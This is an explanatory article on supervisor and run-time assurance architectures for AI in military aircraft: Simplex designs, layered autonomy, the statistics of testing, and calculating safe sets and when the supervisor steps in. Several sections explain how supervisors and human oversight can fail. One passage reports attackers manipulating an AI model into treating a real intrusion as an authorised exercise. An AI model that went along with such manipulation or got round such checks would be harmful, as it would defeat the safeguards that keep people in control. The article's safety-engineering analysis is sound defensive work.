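# Supervisor architectures for AI in military autonomous systems, and why safety should not depend on one safeguard

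## What is a supervisor, and why does AI in military machines need one?

In an autonomous machine, a supervisor is the component with authority to block, correct or replace another component's commands. Engineers add one when they want to use a controller that performs well but that they cannot fully show to be safe in advance. In military aircraft, that controller is increasingly a learned component, meaning software, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from written rules. The supervisor is usually far simpler, so engineers can check it much more thoroughly.

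Recent American flight tests use this arrangement. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 fighter at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The supervisor is a human pilot who stays in the cockpit, monitors the agent and can take back control with a switch.

The X-62A VISTA, a research jet derived from the F-16, has an automatic check on experimental software. Engineers set limits tighter than the aircraft's physical ones, such as its maximum speed, and let the software fly only inside this "sandbox", according to Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*. If the aircraft leaves the sandbox, control passes to a human pilot. In April 2026, AI agents flew the jet through 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, The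 Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reported. A parallel programme on the same jet tested new safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits.

### The control loop

All these aircraft run a feedback loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's state, meaning its position, speed and attitude. A controller computes a command from that state, and actuators such as the control surfaces and the engine carry it out. The sensors then measure the new state, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

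A classical controller, such as a conventional autopilot, computes its command from explicit equations. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mass moving along a line under the command *u* = −*x*₁ − *x*₂, where *x*₁ is the distance from the target and *x*₂ is the speed. The farther the mass strays, or the faster it moves away, the harder the controller pushes it back. From this equation, an engineer can calculate how the mass will move from any starting point and prove that it settles at the target, as long as the actuator can supply the force.

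A trained neural network can fill the same place in the loop, taking in the state and producing a command. It computes the command using thousands or millions of numerical parameters, which were adjusted during training until the network scored well. An engineer can inspect every parameter and still not know what the network will do in a situation that training left out.

### Three meanings of "non-deterministic"

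People often explain the need for a supervisor by calling AI non-deterministic. The word covers three different properties, and they call for different remedies.

Some learned components are random in the literal sense, because they calculate probabilities for several possible outputs and then draw one at random, as chatbots usually do when they pick the next word. The same input can then produce different outputs. Engineers can remove this randomness, for instance by always taking the most probable output.

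A fixed network that does not sample returns the same output every time it receives the same input, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. It is still unpredictable on new inputs, because a slight change can produce a very different output and nobody can list all the changes that will. In *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, Camacho (2026), a director at the software-testing firm Parasoft, does not distinguish this unpredictability from random variation in output. Camacho states that deep-learning models do not give the same outputs for the same inputs, but the examples are shifts in lighting, noise and context, all of which change the input. The difference matters after an accident, because investigators can replay the failure of a fixed network exactly, whereas a network that samples may not repeat its mistake.

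Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. A program is either correct or incorrect for a given input, but the inputs it receives from the outside world vary, so its errors seem to occur at random. Butler and Finelli made this point at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

The remaining property is online learning, in which a component's parameters change while the system is in service. The same input can then produce a different output because the component has changed. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, distinguishes "learned" (static) AI from "learning" (dynamic) AI and calls for separate assurance methods. Developers can do the safety work for learned AI during design and validation, according to a passage of the roadmap quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. Learning AI may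 adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile, according to another passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Test results from before such a change apply only to the earlier version of the component.

For a safety engineer the three properties have one consequence in common, which is that nobody can reliably predict the output in a given situation beforehand. "Non-deterministic AI" is a reasonable name for all of them in that broad sense. (Control engineers also speak of a nondeterministic *model* of an aircraft, meaning one that allows for error in its own predictions. That usage has nothing to do with AI.)

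### Why testing alone cannot establish safety

The obvious way to build trust in an unpredictable component is to test it in flight. The flight time needed depends on how rare a dangerous failure has to be. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. A military programme may accept more risk, so the flight time needed for a looser target of one in 100,000 hours is also worth calculating.

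Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of flying *T* hours without one is then *e*^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers must fly without a dangerous failure for long enough that a component failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting *e*^(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives *T* = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the same rule in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, with a factor of 4.6 instead of 3 for 99% confidence.

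| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | One aircraft flying without pause (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

Twenty jets that each fly 300 hours a year would need 50 years to reach even the first row. These figures are best cases because they assume no failures during the test. A single failure raises the test time required for 95% confidence from about 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. If engineers retrain the component to fix the fault, they have a new component and the count starts again.

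Developers could try to get around the problem by tracking how quickly a program improves as they remove bugs, then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on the debugging records of six programs. For one, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Simulation is a more serious objection. A simulator can run faster than real time and in thousands of copies, so three billion simulated hours are largely a question of computing cost. But the arithmetic holds only if the inputs in service follow the same distribution as the inputs in the test, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two must be identical, not just similar. They describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that the software had none. The assessors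 switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A simulator written by that developer would have left the dependence out. In combat the mismatch is likely to be worse, because an opponent has reason to look for conditions that the testers missed.

*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, describes comprehensive testing as challenging for many AI components. Mathematical proof is an alternative to testing, and researchers have used it to establish safety properties of some neural-network controllers. As of 2021, though, Hobbs and colleagues judged that such systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee.

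### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance keeps a system safe by checking and overriding an unverified controller while it operates, so part of the safety work happens during the flight instead of before it. In Hobbs and colleagues' scheme, the primary controller, which may be a learned component, produces a desired command. The supervisor uses this command and the current state to produce the actual command sent to the machine, which must be safe and as close to the desired command as safety allows. Most of the time, the two commands are identical.

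A monitor is the part of a supervisor that checks one condition, such as distance to the ground. When a monitor detects danger, some supervisors hand the machine to a simple, well-verified backup controller. Others act as a safety filter and change the unsafe command only as much as necessary. Both designs depend on a safe set, meaning the states from which the machine, within its physical limits, can still avoid every forbidden state. A car heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour is already outside the safe set when it is two feet away, because it can no longer stop or turn in time.

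This kind of supervisor suits AI because it works from the state and the command, whatever produced them. Engineers can therefore verify it without understanding the network. Verification does not get harder as the network grows, and engineers do not need to repeat it after retraining.

The idea took shape in the 1990s to solve a different problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute with American defence funding, reported that factories and defence systems were keeping outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop a plant or cause a disaster. The standard protection was to have several identical computers take a majority vote, which led to what the paper called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three,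 the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect, but if they upgrade two and the new version contains a bug, the whole system fails.

Their Simplex architecture monitored the machine's state instead of comparing outputs. New software could control the machine as long as that state stayed within set limits, and a trusted controller would take over if it did not. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members rewrote the control software while it ran and added their own bugs. According to the developers, performance could only improve. In *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) later applied the design to a process for making semiconductors.

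Aircraft designers already knew that a backup mode unlike the primary one forces a choice between simplicity and capability, as Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall noted in *Design Implications from AFTI/F-16 Flight Test*. Lui Sha, first author on the 1995 report, turned that choice into a general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slides on the article, which share its title, give the simple model behind the principle: the chance that software runs for time *t* without failing is *e*^(−*kCt*/*E*), where *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent on developing it and *k* is a constant. Halving the complexity therefore has the same effect as doubling the effort. Sha split the system accordingly into a high-assurance part with classical controllers and a high-performance part for software that is difficult to verify, and neural networks were already among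 the examples.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting method correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, while a verified layer prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually quick.

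A supervisor can check whether a list is sorted correctly, but it often cannot tell whether a steering command is right. In Sha's approach, it checks only whether the simple controller could still handle the aircraft after the command is carried out. If so, the supervisor allows the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can keep stable.

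### The supervisor as a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone is enough to cause the harm the system is meant to prevent. A supervisor over a learned component removes one such point, because a bad command from that component no longer has to cause a crash.

Adding a supervisor can greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a machine is safe. Suppose testers show that a learned component issues an unsafe command less than once in 1,000 hours, which takes about 3,000 hours without one. They also show that the supervisor misses fewer than one unsafe command in 10,000, which by Ladkin and Littlewood's figures takes 30,000 trials without a miss. Together, these rates multiply to less than one accident in 10 million hours, which would take 30 million hours to show by flying alone. But if the learned component issued unsafe commands every minute, even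 a very good supervisor would miss one before long, which is why Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

The sum also depends on the supervisor working in flight as it did in the trials. Sha's guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and the simple part runs on time and does its own job correctly. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that Simplex may not function correctly after a physical failure, because a damaged machine no longer moves as its designers assumed. An aircraft whose wing is damaged in combat may need its supervisor more than before, but the supervisor's model of what the aircraft can do is now wrong. If engineers allowed an unverified component to fly only because a supervisor was monitoring it, there may be no other safeguard to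 keep the supervisor's error from causing a crash.

Installing a second copy may not help. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp recount that the Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its main and backup navigation units, identical in hardware and software, shut down for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The other common remedy is to have a person supervise the machine. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, argues that someone whose only task is to approve a machine's actions is no safeguard, because attention drifts and skills fade. This criticism applies less to the test pilots at Eglin, who sit in the aircraft, watch the agent as their main job and can fly the jet themselves. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board, and a ground operator who does little but confirm its decisions is much closer to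 the case the article describes.

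## What does each layer do, and why are the layers kept apart?

An uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft has to interpret what its sensors detect, decide where to go next and stay safely in the air. Between missions, engineers use its recordings to improve the software. This work falls into four functions: interpretation, planning, learning and supervision. Air forces and their suppliers have mostly kept these functions apart, so that the software hardest to verify has the least authority over the aircraft. One large neural network could in principle do most of the work, turning camera images into movements of the control surfaces. But in *PEACE*, a design for controlling drones, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) object that such end-to-end systems are hard to explain and constrain.

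| Function | Inputs | Outputs | Time scale | Authority | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Sensor data, earlier observations | Labels, confidence, suggestions | Seconds | Advice only | Accuracy on recordings not used in training |
| Planning | Suggestions, fuel, orders, limits | Waypoints and headings | Seconds to minutes | Chooses the route within set bounds | Graded trials in simulation and flight |
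| Learning | Flight recordings, operators' labels | A new version of a model | Between missions | None in flight | Comparison with the old version, release tests |
| Supervision | Proposed command, aircraft's state, limits | The same command, a changed one or a refusal | Every control cycle, or longer if a person must approve | Final | Proof and testing of the supervisor itself |

### One mission, from sensor to control surface

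Shield AI, an American company, makes software that flies uncrewed aircraft. In *Autonomy at the Speed of the Mission*, Schaefer (2026), a vice-president at the company, describes a mission in which one aircraft relays communications while a smaller one searches below for a target. Schaefer explains how the company intends such a system to work but reports no test results.

The smaller aircraft's camera picks up a shape under some trees. A foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, compares the image with earlier observations and recommends a closer look. It can take a second or two because the aircraft doesn't need its answer to stay level. A wrong answer would waste a pass over the trees, so developers can accept statistical evidence that the model is usually right. They would need much more if the answer helped to select a target.

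In Schaefer's design, the recommendation must pass through mission logic and the operator's authority before it becomes a waypoint or a change of heading. The planning software can revise its plan during flight, but only within bounds the operator has set. If the radio link fails, the aircraft follows pre-approved contingency procedures rather than choosing a new objective. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, compares the evidence needed at this level to the assessment of a student pilot. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, he explains that the software must show that it can stay in its assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft before it takes on harder tasks.

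Once the operator approves the closer look, a classical controller carries out the turn, correcting the bank angle many times a second. The supervisor enforces limits such as minimum altitude at the same speed. It can override any command, so it needs the strongest evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, describes where that evidence comes from. The system's architecture defines the interfaces, testing shows how components fail and where to set the monitors' thresholds, and formal verification provides the constraints that the supervisor enforces in flight.

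The aircraft may record more than its radio link can carry. Schaefer proposes that it keep the segments most useful for training, such as those with unfamiliar objects or failed classifications. An operator explains what the segments show, and engineers use them to train a candidate model, which they test before release. The model does not change during the mission, although the rules for retraining differ between programmes.

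### Other ways to divide the work

Layered flight control is much older than current AI. Stengel (1993), in *Toward Intelligent Flight Control*, modelled it on the human nervous system. Declarative functions, comparable to conscious thought, plan goals, monitor the aircraft's systems and switch between modes of control. Procedural functions cover practised skills such as guidance and navigation. Reflexive functions keep the aircraft stable, much as the spinal cord corrects a movement before the brain processes the signal. The levels differ mainly in the speed and size of their actions, with the outer, declarative loops issuing large commands at a slow rate and the inner, reflexive loops making smaller corrections very quickly.

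Stengel's example of the declarative level is AUTOCREW, a set of nine cooperating programs modelled on the crew of a Second World War bomber. The programs contained more than 400 written rules in total, and each ran its tasks in order of urgency. A human pilot who lost confidence in the programs could take full control. Researchers tested AUTOCREW in simulated scenarios that included a missile attack and an incapacitated pilot.

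This hierarchy sorts functions by the kind of reasoning they need rather than by how far engineers can trust them. As a result, it has no independent supervisor. Monitoring sits in the declarative level beside planning, so a fault there could affect both. Stengel called certification critical to success but left it out of the article.

BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) also bases its design on the brain, and makes supervision a separate layer. Its example is a team of drones searching for mobile air-defence systems that threaten a brigade. Reflexes handle collisions and urgent human orders. Tactical reasoning responds to events, for instance by moving one drone to get better reception of an unfamiliar radio signal and sending another to look at the source. Deeper reasoning keeps replanning the whole mission to balance endurance, sensor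 coverage and communications. A governance layer then checks every proposed action against rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geofences (map boundaries the aircraft must not cross).

Like Schaefer's article, this is a company's account of design intent, with no measurements. If governance checks every action before execution, it must also check collision-avoidance actions, and finish in a small fraction of the time left before impact. BAE Systems gives no time limit for the check. It also does not describe how the drones learn, whereas learning between missions is the main subject of Schaefer's article.

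Shield AI's design spreads supervision across mission logic, the operator, run-time assurance and validated flight software. BAE Systems describes a single layer that every action must pass through. A single layer is easier to inspect and leaves less doubt about which rule applies. It is also more clearly a potential single point of failure, because an error in it affects both reflexes and long-term plans.

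Stengel listed three technologies for the hierarchy, in an order that matches its levels from top to bottom: expert systems (programs that reason from written rules), procedural algorithms, and neural networks. Shield AI nearly reverses this order, with a neural network at the top to interpret ambiguous scenes and conventional software at the bottom to fly. This is probably because neural networks have become far better at interpretation but also far larger, which makes them slow to run and hard to verify.

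Some researchers put the learned model much closer to the controls. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes six large language models that each issued flight commands directly to a real drone while a human safety pilot stood by. The paper rates the project at level four of a five-level scale, which runs from using a language model to translate instructions up to using it as an autopilot. The researchers who devised the scale put their own system at level one because they judged that general-purpose language models were not yet capable of more.

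### What separation makes possible

The American Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the U.S. Air Force intends to field about 1,000 of them. Their software has two main parts. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, while mission autonomy carries out the task and is, in Jensen's words, "essentially the pilot in the seat". The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy and another company can supply the rest, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of official slides. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines the interface between the two parts, and the Air Force requires all vendors to comply with it.

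Keeping the layers apart lets an aircraft change its autonomy software in flight, as Anduril's YFQ-44A did on February 24, 2026. The jet flew to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril's own Lattice software then replaced Hivemind and repeated the tasks before the aircraft landed, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

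The safety argument for such a swap depends on what engineers have proved about the lower layer. Suppose they have shown that the flight software rejects any command outside a permitted set *U*, and keeps the aircraft inside its safe set for every command in *U*. This result applies whichever program sends the commands, so it still holds after the swap. If they had shown only that the aircraft was safe with Hivemind's usual commands, they would have to repeat the work for Lattice. Even the stronger result covers only flight safety, and a permitted command could still send the aircraft to the wrong place.

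Official accounts differ on how much re-checking remains. The 2025 slides list a smaller effect on airworthiness as a benefit of the architecture. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* (2026) promises rapid updates with no effect on airworthiness. The slides' claim is easier to defend, because a new program might send commands faster than the old one or use more of a shared computer. Engineers would at least have to confirm that the assumptions behind the interface still hold.

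The time saved also depends on what is being replaced. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a web page promoting the standard, claims that autonomy software can move between aircraft in hours instead of months. In *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025), an Air Force official says that replacing the operator's human-machine interface, once a four-month job, took less than five hours in the laboratory. But Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting the company's AI pilot, Hivemind, to a new aircraft takes weeks.

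Keeping the layers separate can also help when the aircraft changes. *Layered Control of Partially Observed Stochastic Systems* (2026) reuses a small drone's controller after an upgrade adds two control surfaces, which raises the number of variables in the model of the drone's motion from four to eight. An intermediate layer makes the upgraded drone follow the simpler model, with a calculated bound on the average distance between their outputs. In 200 simulated trials, the average stayed close to that bound. A planner could use the bound to decide how much room to leave around an obstacle, but individual flights could still have larger errors because the bound applies only to the average. The trials also assumed calm air.

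Another benefit is that flight-critical code can stay small. Such code can take a lot of work. Engineers preparing the X-62A for AI dogfights changed more than 100,000 lines of it over 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Saab's Gripen E fighter keeps software updates completely separate from flight control. According to European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025), this let Saab fly the jet with Centaur, Helsing's AI agent for air combat, without using an experimental aircraft or having to stay inside military test ranges.

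Separation can also keep a fault in one layer from spreading to others. If the planning software crashes, the flight software can keep the aircraft level and follow a contingency route, as long as the failed program cannot overwrite the flight software's memory or take its processor time. The Air Force slides therefore call for "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical components.

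The flight software can still be wrong. On April 6, 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the other jet in the programme, crashed because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president says that its standard autopilot had 9.3 million flight hours, but that this was a new one for fighter-like manoeuvres, with only about 43 flights. Even if all 43 had been flawless, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 14 flights. A layered design depends on the lower layer being the trustworthy one, and in a new aircraft that layer may have very little service history.

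### What separation costs

Each layer takes time to process its inputs and pass on a result. An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second covers 400 metres if a model takes two seconds to respond. Uysal and colleagues avoid most of this delay by calling a language model once to plan the mission and leaving execution to ordinary software. A separate layer enforces altitude limits and a geofence, and if an action fails, the system can replan only a limited number of times. They have shown in simulation that the design is feasible.

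Human approval takes longer still. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that if a machine can finish an action before anyone can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. Oktenli proposes that a system wait for a limited period before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive. This works for actions the machine can safely leave undone, but not for collision avoidance, where doing nothing is dangerous.

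Interfaces also discard information. When a planner sends a new heading, the supervisor receives a number without the reasons behind it or the planner's confidence in them. Stengel's warning system for microbursts, which are violent downdraughts that can force a landing aircraft into the ground, shows why confidence matters. The system combines weather reports and other evidence into a probability *p* that a microburst lies ahead. Let *L* be the loss from flying into one and *c* the loss from an unnecessary go-around, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. Going around is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *L*). Stengel gives a typical threshold of 0.01 or less, which means treating an encounter as at least 99 times as bad as an unnecessary go-around.

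Suppose the evidence puts the probability of a microburst at 5%. A layer that receives this number will advise a go-around. If the layer below passes on only its most likely conclusion, that there is no microburst, the aircraft will continue to land. Both layers would have worked as designed, and the error would be in the choice of what to send between them.

Information can also flow upwards. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025), a planner trained on examples sends commands to a low-level controller. The controller returns a guaranteed limit on how far the machine's behaviour may depart from the planner's prediction, so the planner can allow for it.

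The people in charge of the system face the same loss of information. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey told Air & Space Forces Magazine that crews need to be able to assess an AI pilot's inputs and outputs intuitively. Jensen wants to use a language model to explain after a flight why the autonomy software acted as it did, but this capability is still in development. If the language model took no part in the original decision, its explanation would be a reconstruction that engineers would have to check against the aircraft's recorded data.

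Layers can also conflict because they use different information. For example, a planner may find its position by matching camera images to a map, while the supervisor enforces a geofence using satellite navigation. If an enemy shifts the satellite position by 300 metres, the supervisor may reject a permitted route that the planner has chosen. Giving both layers the same position estimate would remove this conflict but increase the risk of common-cause failure, because one false position would affect both.

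A supervisor that checks commands one at a time can miss danger that builds up over several commands. Oktenli describes autonomous operations as a series of steps that each look permissible and cause harm only in combination. A reconnaissance aircraft might make 20 permitted detours and then lack the fuel to return. To prevent this, the supervisor has to check the plan as well as the next command, which makes it more complicated and harder to verify.

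### Does the supervisor have to be deterministic?

BAE Systems insists that the governance layer must be deterministic and not another AI. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating mission-critical engineering and operations, similarly uses a rules engine to select between learned agents, which do the demanding work, and validated algorithms, which serve as a fallback. Engineers can inspect written rules before a mission and replay them after an accident.

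Another reason to keep AI out of the final check is that AI can be manipulated. Oktenli cites a cyberattack, disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got an AI model to treat a real intrusion as an authorised defensive exercise. A safeguard inside the model would have been vulnerable to the same deception. Oktenli concludes that the check on permission belongs outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware that the model does not control. This argument supports making the check independent of the model, which making it deterministic would not achieve on its own.

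Literal determinism is also too weak a requirement, because a fixed neural network that does not sample is deterministic but still unpredictable on new inputs. BAE Systems appears to want rules simple enough for engineers to check in every case that matters. Such rules can still deal with uncertainty, as Stengel's microburst warning does by applying a fixed threshold to a probability. They also do not have to give a yes-or-no answer. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a safety filter on an F-16 that used a mathematical rule to blend the pilot's commands with safe ones.

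The harder problem is getting reliable input for the rules. A minimum-altitude rule needs a height measurement, which conventional instruments can supply. A rule against flying near civilians needs a component that can recognise civilians, probably a learned one. The rule itself is still deterministic, but the supervisor's decision is only as reliable as that recognition. This dependence matters most for rules on the use of force.

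The companies also keep human judgement, which is not deterministic in any useful sense. Schaefer combines run-time assurance with operator oversight, and BAE Systems' governance layer checks, among other things, whether a human has authorised the action. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Simple verified rules have a clear advantage for limits, such as altitude, that instruments can measure and that leave no time for discussion. Written rules cannot interpret a scene, but they can require the aircraft to wait for a person when a decision depends on that interpretation.

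## How does a supervisor decide when to step in, and what does it do then?

To enforce even a simple safety rule such as a minimum altitude, a supervisor has to act before the aircraft breaks it, because an aircraft in a steep dive needs room to pull out. Before passing on a command, the supervisor therefore has to work out whether the aircraft could still recover afterwards.

### Obeying the rules is not the same as being safe

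Hobbs and colleagues define the constraint set as the states that break no rule at this moment. The safe set is smaller because it leaves out states from which the system can no longer avoid breaking a rule. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not in the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

Formally, a safe set is a group of permitted states that the machine never leaves once it is inside, as long as a suitable controller is in charge. Its size therefore depends on the controller. The largest safe set, called the viability kernel, contains every state from which some sequence of commands would keep the machine within the rules for ever. It is usually very hard to calculate, so engineers tend to settle for a smaller set, often the states from which one particular backup manoeuvre would work.

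A supervisor with a smaller safe set has to step in earlier. Suppose an aircraft is approaching a cliff and has room to turn away but not to climb over it. A supervisor that can only pull up must treat this state as unsafe, and would have had to step in before the aircraft reached it. If engineers add a turn to its options, the safe set grows and the supervisor can wait longer. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular rule for supervisors with several manoeuvres, which is to wait until only one of them would still work and then carry it out.

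### A worked example: pulling out of a descent

The calculation is easiest to follow for vertical motion alone. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second towards flat ground. It can pull up with a net upward acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity, but the pull-up starts half a second after the supervisor commands it.

During that half-second the aircraft loses 100 × 0.5 = 50 metres. Stopping a descent at speed *v* with acceleration *a* takes a further *v*²/2*a*, which here is 100²/80 = 125 metres, so the aircraft needs 175 metres in total. At 170 metres it has not yet broken any rule, but the supervisor can no longer stop the descent in time.

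Engineers would add a buffer for errors, say 30 metres, which brings the height to 205 metres. They also have to allow for the time between checks. If the supervisor checks every 0.1 seconds, the aircraft falls 10 metres between checks. With a trigger at 205 metres, the supervisor would not step in if it checked at 206 metres. Its next check would come at 196 metres, and the aircraft would level off at 21 metres, inside the buffer. The trigger therefore has to be 10 metres higher, at 215 metres.

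| Descent speed (m/s) | Reaction delay (m) | Pull-up (m) | Buffer (m) | Checking interval (m) | Trigger height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 31 | 30 | 5 | 91 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 30 | 10 | 215 |
| 150 | 75 | 281 | 30 | 15 | 401 |
| 200 | 100 | 500 | 30 | 20 | 650 |

Doubling the speed from 100 to 200 metres a second triples the trigger height, because the pull-up distance grows with the square of the speed. A fixed trigger altitude would therefore be too low for a fast dive or needlessly high for a gentle descent.

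These figures assume that the speed stays constant until the pull-up begins, but a learned component might be pushing the nose down. If it adds 10 m/s² of downward acceleration, the aircraft will reach 106 metres a second in the 0.6 seconds taken up by the checking interval and the delay. It will then need about 17 metres more than the table allows, which is over half the buffer. In Hobbs and colleagues' algorithms, the supervisor avoids this by predicting the state that the desired command would produce by the next check, and it passes the command on only if that state is in the safe set. Here the prediction would also have to cover the reaction delay.

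### Computing the safe set in advance or in flight

The calculation behind the table defines a set of safe states that engineers can work out before the flight. For an aircraft at height *z* descending at speed *v*, the safety margin is *h* = *z* − 0.5*v* − *v*²/80 − 30, and the state is safe when *h* is zero or more. The supervisor only has to evaluate this short expression, which takes almost no computing time and is easy to verify.

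Few real machines have such a convenient formula. Even the simplified aircraft model in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the F-16 safety-filter project, has eight variables, including three angles, the position and the roll rate. One general method is to divide each variable into steps and calculate which combinations are safe. With 100 steps each, two variables give 10,000 combinations, but eight give ten million billion. Much of the difficulty comes from physical limits on the controls. If an aircraft could pull up with unlimited force, engineers could systematically construct a safe set. Some methods need less computation, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that they may find a safe set far smaller than the largest possible one.

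Alternatively, the supervisor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight. It predicts the state that the desired command would produce, then simulates the recovery from there. Every point on the simulated path must satisfy the rules, and the path must end in a state that the aircraft can maintain indefinitely, such as level circling in clear air. (A helicopter or a ground vehicle could come to rest.) This end condition allows a simulation of a few seconds to show that the aircraft will also remain safe afterwards.

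A simulation is easier to update than a stored safe set when conditions change. If a hill is ahead, the supervisor can include its height in the next simulation, whereas engineers would have to recompute the safe set. But the simulation checks the path only at separate points. At 100 metres a second, points half a second apart leave gaps of 50 metres, enough to miss a radio mast. Engineers can place the points closer together or apply stricter limits at each one. Prediction errors also grow along the path, so a long recovery is harder to simulate accurately than a short one.

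Engineers can combine the two approaches. If they calculate a larger set of safe end states before the flight, the supervisor doesn't have to simulate as far ahead.

In-flight simulation also means that engineers don't have to prove in advance that every recovery the backup controller proposes will be safe, because the supervisor checks each one during flight. It stores the last recovery that passed, and the aircraft can follow that one if the next proposal fails the check. The backup controller could therefore be a neural network, as it is in one system that Hobbs and colleagues cite. The safety argument then depends on the simulation and on the aircraft being able to follow the predicted path.

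### Switching to a backup controller and back again

When a command fails the check, the supervisor's simplest response is to ignore it and use the backup controller's command. The supervisor then has to decide when to return control. An unlatched supervisor does so as soon as the danger condition clears. A latched one keeps the backup controller in charge until the machine meets a separate release condition.

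The descent example shows the problem with returning control too soon. Suppose the supervisor takes over at 215 metres and hands control back once the aircraft is above the trigger height for its current speed. After the half-second delay, the pull-up begins at 165 metres. About 2.1 seconds later, the aircraft is at 43 metres and still descending, at 17 metres a second. That is the trigger height for that speed, so the supervisor returns control to the component that caused the dive. If that component pushes the nose down again, the supervisor has to take over almost at once.

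Control can then pass rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chatter. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) reports chatter in a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor predicted recoveries in flight and switched controllers without latching. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators and interrupt other onboard equipment.

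One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking control and returning it. In the example, the supervisor could take control at the trigger height and hand it back only once the aircraft is climbing and 100 metres above that height. Latching is stricter and keeps the supervisor in control until a release condition is met, which might be a fixed time on the recovery path, a particular position and attitude, or a person's approval. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s out of dives, continues its recovery until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

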